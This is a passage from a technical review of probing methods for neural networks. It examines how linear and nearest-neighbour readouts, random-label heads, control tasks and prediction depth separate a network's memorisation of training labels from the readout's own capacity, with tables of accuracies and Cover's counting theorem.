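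| Network and dataset | Network | Readout, given labels | Gain in points | Relative gain | Readout, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 28.3% | 85.2% | 56.9 | 201% | 96.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 32.1% | 83.4% | 51.3 | 160% | 95.8% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 25.6% | 73.9% | 48.3 | 189% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 43.9% | 23.9 | 119% | 65.8% |
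| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 32.4% | 12.8 | 65% | 48.4% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 18.3% | 29.3% | 11.0 | 60% | 43.7% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.4% | 5.0% | 1.5 | 45% | 15.0% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 14% | 2.3% |

The gains are very large on the two easiest datasets, moderate on CIFAR-10 and almost nil for AlexNet at this corruption degree.

### How 72% wrong labels can still define a class

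It may seem impossible to learn the digit 3 from images of which only 28% show a 3. But each of the other nine digits makes up just 8% of those images, and averaging takes advantage of this. If the codes do not depend on the given labels, the mean code of the images labelled c is

m_c = (1 − p)μ_c + pμ

where μ_c is the mean code of the images that truly belong to class c, and μ is the mean over all images. The second term is the same for every class, so it cannot change which class scores highest when a readout multiplies a new code by each class mean. Corruption only shrinks the differences between the scores, and with about 6,000 MNIST images per label there is enough data to measure them.

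The network has to fit every label, so it can't average in this way. Its test accuracy on MNIST looks more like that of a K-NN readout that copies the label of one neighbour. If the codes were sorted perfectly by digit, such a readout would score 82%, 64%, 46% and 28% at corruption degrees of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The convolutional network scored 87.5%, 69.4%, 47.1% and 28.3%. Much of the gap between the network and the linear readout may therefore arise because they use the same codes differently.

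### Comparing readouts

Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried logistic regression, K-NN with five neighbours, and nearest class mean, which compares a code with the mean code of each class. They fitted them all to the corrupted labels and found broadly similar accuracies, with no readout consistently best. At corruption degrees of 20% and 40%, the subspace readout was more accurate than logistic regression and nearest class mean on most layers of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 and of the fully connected MNIST network. Of these three, nearest class mean was generally the most accurate on the convolutional networks and logistic regression the least.

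The K-NN readout was at a disadvantage at high corruption. Even if a layer sorted images perfectly by class and the neighbours' labels were independent, five neighbours would give the true class only about 42% of the time at a corruption degree of 80%, so a low K-NN score there would be weak evidence that the layer separated the classes poorly.

In a follow-up paper of March 2026, Ketha and Ramaswamy proved that the subspace readout is quadratic. The cosine of the angle between a code x and its projection is the length of the projection divided by the length of x. The length of x is the same for every class, so the smallest angle belongs to the class with the largest

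(x·p₁)² + (x·p₂)² + … + (x·p_k)²

where p₁ to p_k are the perpendicular unit directions that span the subspace. In the example with three units, "cat" scores 2² + 1² = 5 and "dog" scores 1. Because of the squares, this readout can draw curved boundaries, which the output layer of a network cannot. Its success therefore doesn't show that the information was available in a linear form.

The class-direction readout is a linear readout with one direction per class. Each direction is the top principal component of the codes with that class's label, reversed if the mean code points the other way. The readout predicts the class whose direction has the largest inner product with the new code. It was often more accurate than the subspace readout, especially at high corruption degrees. The main exception was ResNet-18, where the subspace readout was far more accurate on the early layers.

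When a network is trained on partly wrong labels, its test accuracy usually peaks early and then declines as it fits the wrong labels. In most cases, Ketha and Ramaswamy found at least one or two layers where logistic regression's accuracy largely followed this decline. On their best layers, the other two readouts lost less accuracy and levelled off at a higher value. Late in training, when a large share of the labels was wrong, the class-direction readout almost always beat logistic regression, although both are linear.

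Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it is fitted to the corrupted labels, whereas the other two only describe the shape of each class. The squared-error formula supports this and suggests a strong penalty β as a remedy. When β is very large, (FᵀF + βI)⁻¹ is close to I/β, so W is close to FᵀY/β. Each class's weights are then proportional to the sum of its training codes. If the classes are equal in size, the readout scores a code by its inner product with each class mean, so it uses class averages instead of fitting each label.

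The logistic regression was trained for 20 passes with the Adam optimiser, and the paper mentions neither standardisation nor a penalty. The decline in its accuracy on new images could therefore come partly from these settings. Someone who used only this readout would conclude that a layer had lost its ability to classify new images, although the class directions would show that much of that ability remained.

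### Putting the class directions into the network

A network's output layer is a linear rule applied to the last hidden layer, so class directions can replace its weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy made this replacement and set the layer's biases to zero. The edited network makes the same predictions as the class-direction readout of its last hidden layer, without further training.

Late in training, test accuracy in most cases rose immediately and substantially, so the gain does not depend on curved boundaries or on a layer that the output cannot reach. ResNet-18 was again an exception. No readout tested on its later layers beat the network itself, and at low degrees of corruption the edit made the network worse.

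For several networks, they also measured accuracy on the corrupted training labels, which fell to roughly the share of labels that were correct. A network that always returned the true class would have the same accuracy, which suggests that the edited networks had stopped returning most of the wrong labels. In another experiment, they made the edit after 40 passes and then trained on the same corrupted data for 60 more. In many cases test accuracy declined again, though usually less than without the edit. These results come from a single run of each network.

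### The mislabelled training examples

A readout can classify new images accurately yet assign few of the mislabelled training images to their true class. Ketha and Ramaswamy measured the share of these training images that the subspace readout assigned to their true class, using the layer where it classified new images best. At a corruption degree of 80%, the share was 72% for the convolutional MNIST network and 66% for the Fashion-MNIST one, but only 8% for the fully connected MNIST network and 0.06% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

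The readout of the fully connected MNIST network classifies about 83% of new digits correctly, but on training digits it almost always reproduces the wrong labels. We cannot tell from these results alone whether the network or the readout stored those labels, because subspaces in a layer of 2,048 units can themselves have a large capacity.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, also found correct answers to memorised examples in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They trained a small four-layer network on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of the sums, they replaced the answer with a number that differed from the correct one in every digit. After 4,000 training steps, the network gave the correct answer to nearly all of the sums with wrong answers, although it had never seen their correct answers. It later learned the wrong answers almost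 perfectly and still solved new sums.

Du and colleagues then applied the finished network's own output layer to the codes of earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. For the mislabelled sums, the code at layer 2 gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. At layer 3 the figures were about 0% and 100%. The researchers avoided relying on a fitted readout because it could learn to predict the first digit of a sum from the first digits of the two numbers. The logit lens has no weights to fit, so it can't have memorised anything itself.

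On a second task, the network had to combine two facts to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" A linear readout fitted at layer 5 of 8 recovered the correct answer to over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. Du and colleagues deliberately used few wrong labels and expect generalisation to collapse when there are many more, so these results don't extend to a corruption degree of 80%.

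### Does the ability to classify survive inside the network?

Ketha and Ramaswamy conclude that networks trained on wrong labels keep much more ability to classify new images than their outputs show. But in their own comparison with untrained networks, the subspace readout of the fully connected MNIST network at a corruption degree of 80% does better with random initial weights than after training, so the headline figure of 83% is no evidence that training produced useful codes. The follow-up, which compares the best layer of each network, reports similar exceptions for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network at 80% and for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 60% and 80%.

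The same problem appears in ResNet-18's early layers, where the subspace readout gives its best results. At high corruption degrees, the readout on some of these layers is more accurate before training than the network itself is at any point during training. On the first layer tested, the readout's accuracy then barely changes as the network trains. That layer keeps information that was already available with random weights, so the readout's accuracy there is weak evidence of what the network learned.

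In most other combinations, however, the best trained layer beats the best untrained one. With the class-direction readout, Ketha and Ramaswamy found one exception, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80%. In every network they tested, the subspace readout fitted to true labels did better on at least one trained layer than on the same layer before training. So training on partly wrong labels usually improves the codes, but by less than the comparison with the network's own accuracy implies.

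Ketha and Ramaswamy note that the subspace readout tends to do best on the layers with the most activations. In their ResNet-18, the layers narrow from 16,384 activations to 512 with depth, while in the fully connected networks they widen from 128 to 2,048. Width could therefore explain an apparent advantage of early layers in the ResNet-18 and of late layers in the fully connected networks. It doesn't affect comparisons between trained and untrained versions of the same layer, which are equally wide, but it can distort a ranking of layers by depth. Projecting all codes to the same number of dimensions before fitting would make the ranking fairer.

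The published gains are also biased upward because the best layer was chosen by its accuracy on the test images, so the readout's score is the highest of several while the network has only one. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 83%, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, and the best of four equally good layers would score about 0.4 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if the layers make errors on the same images.

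Choosing the layer on the same held-out images used to report its accuracy cannot explain a gain of 51 points, but it could account for AlexNet's gain of 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet. For ResNet-18 at a corruption degree of 20%, the linear readout scored 0.28 points below the network even with this advantage. Choosing the layer on one part of the held-out images and reporting its accuracy on the rest would remove the advantage. Ketha and Ramaswamy did this in a separate experiment on relabelling the training data, choosing the layer on 20% of the test set.

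MNIST is a weak test because its digits are easy to classify from raw pixels. Alain and Bengio found that a linear readout of the pixels, fitted to true labels, misclassified 8% of test digits. The layers of an untrained convolutional network reduced this error to 2%, and most of the reduction came from the first ReLU. A readout fitted to true labels can therefore reach 95% or 96% accuracy even when the network is untrained.

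The best evidence comes from harder data at lower levels of label corruption. On CIFAR-100 at 40% corruption, AlexNet classified 20.5% of test images correctly and its subspace readout classified 31.4%, while the same architecture trained on clean labels reached 36.8%. The readout's 10.9-point gain over the corrupted network's own output is too large to come from the choice of layer, and the readout also did better on this network than on an untrained AlexNet.

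Even a real gain from the readout may only recover accuracy the network had earlier in training. Even at a corruption degree of 80%, Ketha and Ramaswamy's fully connected MNIST network had an accuracy of over 90% at its best point in training, more than the readout recovers at the end. In the follow-up, the accuracies of the network and the readout usually rise together before they diverge. The simplest explanation is that the network first learns to recognise the classes, and fitting the wrong labels later disturbs its output more than its hidden layers.

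It is uncertain how long this ability would last with further training. Ketha and Ramaswamy stopped training once a network had fitted nearly all its labels, and neural collapse mostly develops later. After full collapse, a readout based on class means would make the same predictions as the network, so it would lose its advantage at the last hidden layer, though it might keep it at earlier layers.

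## Separating the readout's own memorisation from the network's

The readout that returned almost all of Ketha and Ramaswamy's wrong MNIST labels may have memorised them itself, because a readout with enough weights can fit labels that the network was never trained on. A theorem from the 1960s gives the exact limit for linear readouts.

### Cover's counting theorem

Suppose that N codes, each with d activations, get two-class labels. There are 2ᴺ ways to label them, and a linear readout can fit a labelling only if a flat boundary separates the two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that meet this condition, and a journal version of 1965 gave the theorem its usual date. For a readout with a constant term, the count is

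separable labellings = 2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(m, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items out of m. The formula assumes that the codes are in general position, which means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. In a plane, for instance, no three points may lie on a line. Four such points have 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If they are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

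Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. Let S(N, D) be the number of separable labellings of N points with D = d + 1 weights, counting the constant. For some of these labellings, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. A tiny shift of that boundary then puts the point on either side, so each of these labellings produces two new ones. All the others produce one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so there are S(N, D − 1) labellings of the first kind, and

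S(N + 1, D) = S(N, D) + S(N, D − 1)

Repeating this step down to a single point gives the sum above.

Dividing the sum by 2ᴺ gives the probability of at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With up to d + 1 codes, there are at most d tosses, so every labelling is separable. With 2(d + 1) codes, there are 2d + 1 tosses, and exactly half of all labellings are separable. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per weight. When d is large, the separable fraction falls sharply around this capacity. With 512 activations, a linear readout can fit about 99% of the labellings of 950 codes, 50% of those of 1,026 codes and 1% of those of 1,100 codes.

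### Capacity at 512 and 16,384 activations

A readout that cannot fit random labels perfectly can still fit many of them. Least squares gives a convenient estimate of how many. If no code has unusual influence on the fit, each example's own label has weight h = (d + 1)/N in its prediction, and the other labels add noise with variance h(1 − h). For two classes, the expected training accuracy is then about Φ(√(h/(1 − h))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same reasoning gives the last column of the table.

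| Activations | Examples | Separable two-class labellings | Training accuracy, two random classes | Training accuracy, ten random classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 10,000 | fewer than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 59% | 26% |
| 512 | 50,000 | fewer still | 54% | 16% |
| 16,384 | 10,000 | all | 100% | 100% |
| 16,384 | 50,000 | fewer than 1 in 10¹³⁰⁰ | 76% | 73% |

The codes in Ketha and Ramaswamy's ResNet-18 range from 512 to 16,384 activations. A linear readout of the widest layer, trained on 50,000 examples with entirely random ten-class labels, would fit 73% of the labels even if the codes were pure noise, compared with 10% for guessing.

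With ten classes, the readout has ten weight vectors and picks the class with the highest score. It can still fit any labels on up to d + 1 codes in general position, because it can give each code a score of one for its own label and zero for the rest. With more codes, Cover's theorem gives only a necessary condition, which is that every two classes must be separable from each other. With random labels, any two classes together contain about a fifth of the examples. At 512 activations and 10,000 examples, a pair has about 2,000 codes, far above 2(d + 1) = 1,026, so a perfect fit is practically impossible. At 16,384 activations and 50,000 examples, a pair has about 10,000 codes, and a boundary can separate any one pair, but the theorem does not establish whether the same ten weight vectors can separate all 45 pairs at once.

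These estimates can be useful even when real codes don't look like noise. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022, *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*) passed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images through fixed transforms, then trained linear classifiers on the outputs with random two-class labels. One transform was random weights followed by ReLU, equivalent to one layer of an untrained network. The training loss was indistinguishable from the theoretical loss for Gaussian noise. With almost no penalty on the weights, the loss depended only on the ratio of examples to dimensions. With a larger penalty, it also depended on how the codes' variance was spread across directions, so training a network can change a readout's random-label accuracy by changing that spread.

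The number of activations can overstate the capacity. Gerace and colleagues note that the rank of the codes (the number of dimensions they span) replaces d when it is smaller than the number of activations. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend Cover's theorem to data that lie on several low-dimensional pieces, and find a capacity of twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. A wide layer after neural collapse could therefore have a much smaller practical capacity than its width suggests.

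### Random-label heads

Becker and colleagues measure a network's memorisation by a readout's success on random labels. They give every training image a random label in addition to its class, and attach a second output layer, the random-label head, to the last hidden layer. The head learns the random labels while the rest of the network learns only the classes.

The main network is ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches, trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. There are 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images share each one and guessing would give 0.001% accuracy. The head is a single linear layer, yet it reached about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before the network's training and test accuracies diverged, at around the 20th of 90 passes through the data.

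A low score early in training might have meant only that the head needed more time. Becker and colleagues therefore froze the network after each pass and trained a head from scratch on its codes. These heads also scored low in the early passes, and on the untrained network they failed to fit the labels. In another run, the researchers placed a head after each of the network's 12 blocks. The score was near zero after the first block and rose with depth. Since the first block's output still contains much detail about each image, they conclude that the head does not memorise by itself and that the score reflects the network's codes.

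### Can the head store the labels by itself?

The last hidden layer has 768 activations, so the head has 768 × 100,000, or about 77 million, weights. A list of all the random labels takes about 21 million bits. The head therefore has more than three weights for every bit it needs to store.

Here is one way it could use them. Suppose that every image has its own label and all codes have the same length r. Let each label's weight vector be the code of its image. An image then scores r² for its own label and r² cos θ for another image's label, where θ is the angle between the two codes. If the codes all differ, cos θ is below 1, so every image scores highest for its own label. With the codes (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), for example, the first image scores 5 for its own label and 4 and 0 for the others.

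The codes don't even need equal lengths if the head has constants. Setting the constant for each weight vector w to −½‖w‖² makes the score for a code h

h·w − ½‖w‖² = ½‖h‖² − ½‖h − w‖²

This score is highest for the stored code nearest to h. A linear head with one label per image can therefore act as a K-NN readout with K = 1 and return every training label. Becker and colleagues got a higher score with one label per image than with 100,000 labels, which they attribute to the head's larger capacity.

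Sharing labels between images makes the task harder, but not by much. Suppose that N codes consist of d independent random numbers each and that n labels are assigned at random. Let each label's weight vector be the sum of its codes. A code then contributes about d to the score of its own label, while the N/n or so codes under any label add noise of typical size √(dN/n). The ratio of signal to noise is

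√(dn/N)

For ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, the right label's signal is about 7.7 times the standard deviation of the noise. The largest of 100,000 random noise terms is typically only about 4.4 times that standard deviation, so the right label would almost always score highest. A head of this size could fit nearly all the random labels for 1.28 million vectors of pure noise. If the codes varied equally in 300 directions instead of 768, this rule would still get about 68% right, but with 100 directions it would get 6% and with 50 about 1%. The range of scores that Becker and colleagues report, from almost zero to 70%, could therefore come from a change in how many directions the codes vary in.

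Their experiments with the number of labels fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, they used WideResNet-16-4, a convolutional network whose last layer has 256 activations. As they increased the number of labels, the score fell and then rose to full memorisation. Applying the same rule to 50,000 random codes of that width produces a similar curve.

| Random labels | Guessing | Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy on random codes |
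|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.7 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7.2 | nearly 100% |

Becker and colleagues explain the curve similarly: more labels make guessing harder but also give the head more weights. They conclude that the head must be large enough to measure all of the network's memorisation, and chose 10,000 labels for CIFAR-100. But random codes also score nearly 100% at that setting, so a full score doesn't show whether the network has memorised its images or merely gives them different codes.

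Two further experiments support the same conclusion. With only 1,024 labels, the head fitted the labels of small subsets of CIFAR-100 but not those of the full set. With ten labels, adding a large enough hidden layer to the head greatly raised the score.

The evidence from wider networks has a related problem, because widening a network also lengthens its codes and so enlarges the head. Becker and colleagues report that random-label accuracy rises with the width of a WideResNet and correlates strongly with how well a network of the same width fits random labels when all its layers are trained on them. They infer that the network's capacity, not the head's, determines the score. But the three narrowest networks have codes of 64, 128 and 256 activations, and random codes of those lengths would score about 40%, 90% and nearly 100%.

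*Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (Becker and Risse, 2024) used an earlier version of the method, with ten random labels and a separate head for each of the hundred CIFAR-100 classes. Each head had to fit the labels of only 500 images, using 256 activations. Least squares would fit about 93% of such labels from random activations, so the paper's score of almost 100% is weak evidence about the network.

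### What the untrained baseline shows

If the head has enough weights to fit random codes, its failure on the untrained network must come from the codes, which may be almost parallel. The construction above still labels every image correctly in that case, but by tiny margins, and training may never find the necessary weights.

The existence of a solution does not guarantee that training will reach it. The mistake bound for the multiclass perceptron, a simple learning rule for linear classifiers, shows why. *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) gives this bound as 2(R/γ)², where R is the length of the longest code and γ is the margin by which the right class outscores the others when the weight vectors have a combined length of one. For N codes of equal length with one label each, the construction guarantees a bound of 2N/(1 − c)², where c is the largest cosine between two codes.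 If c is 0.99, this worst-case bound is about 26 billion mistakes for ImageNet, while 90 passes through the data present only 115 million examples.

The untrained baseline therefore rules out the explanation that the head can fit these labels on any codes within the available training time. It also shows that training made the images easier to tell apart. But a network that learns to respond to fur, wheels and backgrounds will make new photographs easier to tell apart as well as the ones it trained on, without storing any of them.

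Assigning random labels to images the network was not trained on would separate these possibilities. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so a researcher could fit one head to those and another to 50,000 training images, with the same number of labels and the same settings. If both heads scored equally well, the measure would reflect how the network spreads images in general. Only a higher score on the training images would show that training on those particular images mattered. Becker and colleagues do not report this comparison.

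### Training a network against the head

Becker and colleagues also used the head to change the network. The head still learns the random labels, but the layers below it receive a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the head gives to the example's assigned random label. (The published formula omits the minus sign, without which the penalty would have the opposite effect.) A strong enough penalty reduced the random-label accuracy to chance.

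The penalty's effect on test accuracy depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, it lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. Using ten heads, each with a different set of random labels, raised test accuracy to 69.2%. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy fell, even with a weak penalty. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 behaved like the WideResNet, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture.

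Becker and colleagues suggest that features specific to single images help when a dataset covers its classes thinly and hurt when it covers them well. Their evidence is that the penalty improved test accuracy on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset, and that it helped considerably when they added wrong labels. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, which is consistent with Feldman's argument about rare subpopulations. Near-duplicates account for some of the loss on CIFAR-100, since the penalty did less harm on ciFAIR-100.

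Penalising the last block also lowered random-label accuracy in blocks 10 to 12 but raised it in blocks 2 to 6. Accuracy on the real classes rose in the earlier blocks too, and blocks 10 and 11 became more accurate than block 12 on test images. Penalising all 12 blocks at once lowered random-label accuracy in every block but did not improve test accuracy.

When the researchers penalised only block 8, random-label accuracy approached zero in that block but recovered quickly in later ones. The later blocks receive the image only through block 8's output, so that output must still have contained the details that distinguish individual images, in a form or place that the head could not use. A score near zero, in block 8 or in an untrained network, therefore does not show that these details are absent.

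Fitting a new head is a partial check on whether a penalty has only hidden the information. Becker and colleagues froze a network trained with the penalty and fitted a new head to the same random labels. The new head reached 14.65%, compared with about 70% without the penalty, so the penalty had made the labels much harder to recover, but not impossible. New random labels would be a stricter test, because the network had trained against these particular groups of 13 images.

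### Comparisons with other measures of memorisation

The best evidence for the random-label score comes from ImageNet networks trained with 10% wrong labels. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, three standard ways to reduce overfitting, each lowered both the random-label accuracy and the network's accuracy on the wrongly labelled images. The penalty had the same two effects, while accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed high. A network can return a wrong label only by memorising it, so the score fell along with memorisation in these experiments. This doesn't show that the score measures how much a network has memorised, because the same interventions may also make codes less spread out.

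For individual images, the score hardly agrees with leave-out memorisation scores. Becker and colleagues averaged the head's random-label accuracy on each CIFAR-100 image over 50 training runs and found a correlation of 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's leave-out scores, so one explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. Noise does not explain the low correlation, because separate estimates of an image's random-label accuracy correlated at about 0.9.

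They argue that the leave-out score measures whether a network can generalise to an image from the rest of the training set. For example, two near-identical photos would both get low scores even if the network had memorised both, because each makes up for the other's absence. This is a fair description of the leave-out score, but it does not show that the random-label score measures memorisation. An image whose code lies far from all others would also be consistently easy to label, whether or not the network had trained on it.

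Membership tests give a more direct comparison. A separate classifier used the sorted output scores of the normally trained ImageNet network to distinguish training images from new ones with 64.27% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With the penalty designed to remove memorisation, set to the strength that gave the best test accuracy, the classifier's accuracy fell only to 62.27%, so most of the detectable trace of the training images remained.

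### Control tasks and selectivity

Language-model researchers have long used random labels for the opposite purpose, to measure what the readout contributes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined readouts that predict a word's part of speech from the codes of ELMo, an early language model. Such a readout might detect grammatical information in the code, or it might identify the word and output its usual part of speech, memorised during training.

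Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag out of 45, which it keeps in every sentence. The word "dog" might always be an adverb, for instance. A readout can learn these tags only by recognising each word and storing its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear readout of ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A readout with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely changed accuracy on real tags but made the readout much better at memorising random ones. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such readouts, did not help consistently.

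Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for linear readouts, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns. The untrained network takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input but combines them with random weights.

| Codes | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
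| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On real tags alone, layer 2 is hardly better than the untrained network. Its advantage appears when accuracy on random tags is also considered, because a readout can recognise words more easily in the untrained codes. Without training, random-label accuracy is at its highest in this network but was near zero in Becker and colleagues' transformer. The score evidently depends on how easily a readout can identify individual inputs, and training can make this easier or harder.

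Success on random labels depends on both the readout, which stores the labels, and the network, which must produce codes distinct enough to attach them to. Hewitt and Liang attribute this success to the readout, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to the network, so neither attribution is right in general. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption that the codes contribute nothing. Its readout, which poses the task to the language model as a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked the least selective, although other tests had suggested the reverse.

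Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between readouts of the same codes. Two layers may differ in selectivity because one contains more of the property in question or because one makes individual inputs harder to recognise.

### Words that a readout has met before

A researcher can also measure a readout's memorisation without inventing labels. In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Rosa and colleagues (2020) split the training sentences at random into two halves and fitted the readout to one half. On test sentences, they then compared its accuracy on words that had occurred only in that half with its accuracy on words that had occurred only in the other half. Because the split was random, the two groups of words are comparable, and any difference in accuracy measures how much the readout relies on memorising words.

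They applied the method to part-of-speech readouts of a network that translates Czech into English. The table shows linear readouts fitted to each word's vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs, and to the encoder's output, which also depends on the rest of the sentence.

| Codes | Sentences | Words met in fitting | Words not met | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% | 24.1 |
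| Word vectors | 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 5.4 |
| Encoder output | 50 | 90.5% | 87.3% | 3.3 |
| Encoder output | 30,000 | 95.8% | 95.9% | 0.0 |

When trained on few sentences, the readout mostly memorised the word vectors. More data forced it to use patterns shared by many words, so accuracy fell on familiar words and rose on unfamiliar ones. With 30,000 sentences, a readout with a hidden layer still had an accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar words of 4.1 points on word vectors and 1.6 points on encoder output.

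The method works mainly for rare words. A word that occurs in k training sentences has only about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of falling entirely into a given half, so common words almost never count. Images don't have this problem, because each normally occurs once. The equivalent test for images splits the training codes into halves, as described earlier.

### Choosing the controls

No single control isolates the network's contribution, because each changes only one of the things that affect a readout's score.

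| Control | Procedure | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Fit the same readout to the same architecture with its initial weights | The architecture and random weights produce the score |
| Raw input | Fit the same readout to the pixels | The input is already easy enough to classify |
| Shuffled labels | Keep the codes and refit the readout to shuffled labels | The readout has stored the labels itself |
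| Unseen images | Compare equal numbers of training images and new images, both with arbitrary labels | The network separates all images equally well |
| Equal dimension | Project all codes to the same number of dimensions | A wider layer gives the readout more weights |
| Growing sample | Refit with more and more examples and a fixed set of classes | There are too few examples to test the readout's capacity |

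The untrained baseline needs its own check, such as a comparison with a constant prediction. This comparison would have shown that the colour readout of Graziani and colleagues had failed.

Shuffling labels is most informative for networks trained on partly wrong labels. A complete shuffle destroys the labels' link to image content as well as to individual images, so a readout may outperform the shuffled control by recognising the classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning helps to predict its label. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main readouts still outperform this control.

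The equivalent for images is to shuffle the given labels within each true class. The number of deer labelled "frog" stays the same, but different deer carry the label. Suppose a readout returns 90% of the wrong given labels, and 85% when refitted after the shuffle. Its own capacity can then explain most of the score. If it returns only 10% after the shuffle, the network must have arranged the codes according to the labels it was trained on. Results vary between shuffles, so it is worth averaging over ten of them, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does with its shuffled control.

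The comparison fails if the readout can fit any set of labels. With 16,384 activations and 10,000 examples, it would fit all the labels before and after the shuffle, whatever the network had memorised. The researcher should first add examples or project the codes to fewer dimensions until the readout can no longer fit the shuffled labels. With ten random classes and 512 dimensions, increasing the examples from 10,000 to 50,000 lowers the readout's own training accuracy from about 26% to 16%. The readout would still score near 100% on a network that had memorised random labels and collapsed its codes around them.

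## Checking the readings against retraining and changes to the weights

The controls described so far help to separate the network's contribution to a score from the readout's, but the score still describes only the codes in the hidden layers. Retraining and changes to the weights provide evidence without a readout. Retraining without an image shows whether the network needed that image to learn its label, so it can check what readouts suggest about single images. Replacing or removing weights shows which parts of the network produce the label, which can check what readouts suggest about layers.

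### Prediction depth

A K-NN readout at every layer gives each image a sequence of predicted classes. Baldock and colleagues summarised this sequence as the image's prediction depth, the earliest point from which all the readouts agree with the network's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They used K = 30 and also placed readouts on the raw input (depth 0) and on the output probabilities.

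The table shows how a typical cat image and a deer image labelled "frog" might pass through a six-layer network. The last column shows the same deer image in a network that was not trained on it.

| Readout | Typical cat | Deer labelled "frog" | Same deer, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | dog | horse | horse |
| Layer 1 | dog | horse | horse |
| Layer 2 | cat | deer | deer |
| Layer 3 | cat | deer | deer |
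| Layer 4 | cat | deer | deer |
| Layer 5 | cat | frog | deer |
| Layer 6 | cat | frog | deer |
| Network's answer | cat | frog | deer |
| Prediction depth | 2 | 5 | 2 |

An example's depth is the layer where the final unbroken run of agreement begins. If the readout at layer 3 had given "dog" for the cat, the cat's depth would be 4.

Linear readouts would not have worked here. When Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression on VGG16, it separated the whole CIFAR-10 training set after the first convolution. That layer normally has 65,536 activations for at most 50,000 images, so a linear readout could probably have fitted any labels. Nearly every training image would then have had a depth close to zero. Lukasik and colleagues later made linear readouts usable by first averaging each filter's activations into a single number.

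To find out what the depth measures, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four datasets. Each network trained on a random 90% of the images, so every image was left out about 25 times. The networks nearly always gave the same answer for left-out images with a low average depth, though that answer was sometimes wrong. At greater depths they could disagree more, and the lowest level of agreement fell roughly linearly with depth. A test image's depth in one network also predicted how much 24 other networks would agree on it.

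Networks were more likely to classify images with a low prediction depth correctly, and they learned these images earlier in training. These images also had larger margins, where the margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between depth and the logarithm of the margin was −0.70. Prediction depth therefore measures a kind of difficulty that mostly carries over from one training run to the next.

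### Difficult images and memorised images

If networks fit all their training images, an image's leave-out memorisation score is one minus the networks' accuracy on it when it is left out of training, so harder images often have higher memorisation scores. Baldock and colleagues did not compute these scores, but they measured each image's depth both with and without training on it, and the two depths together suggest what the scores would be.

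| Depth when left out | Depth when included | CIFAR-10 images labelled "bird" | Likely leave-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Small garden birds | Near 0 |
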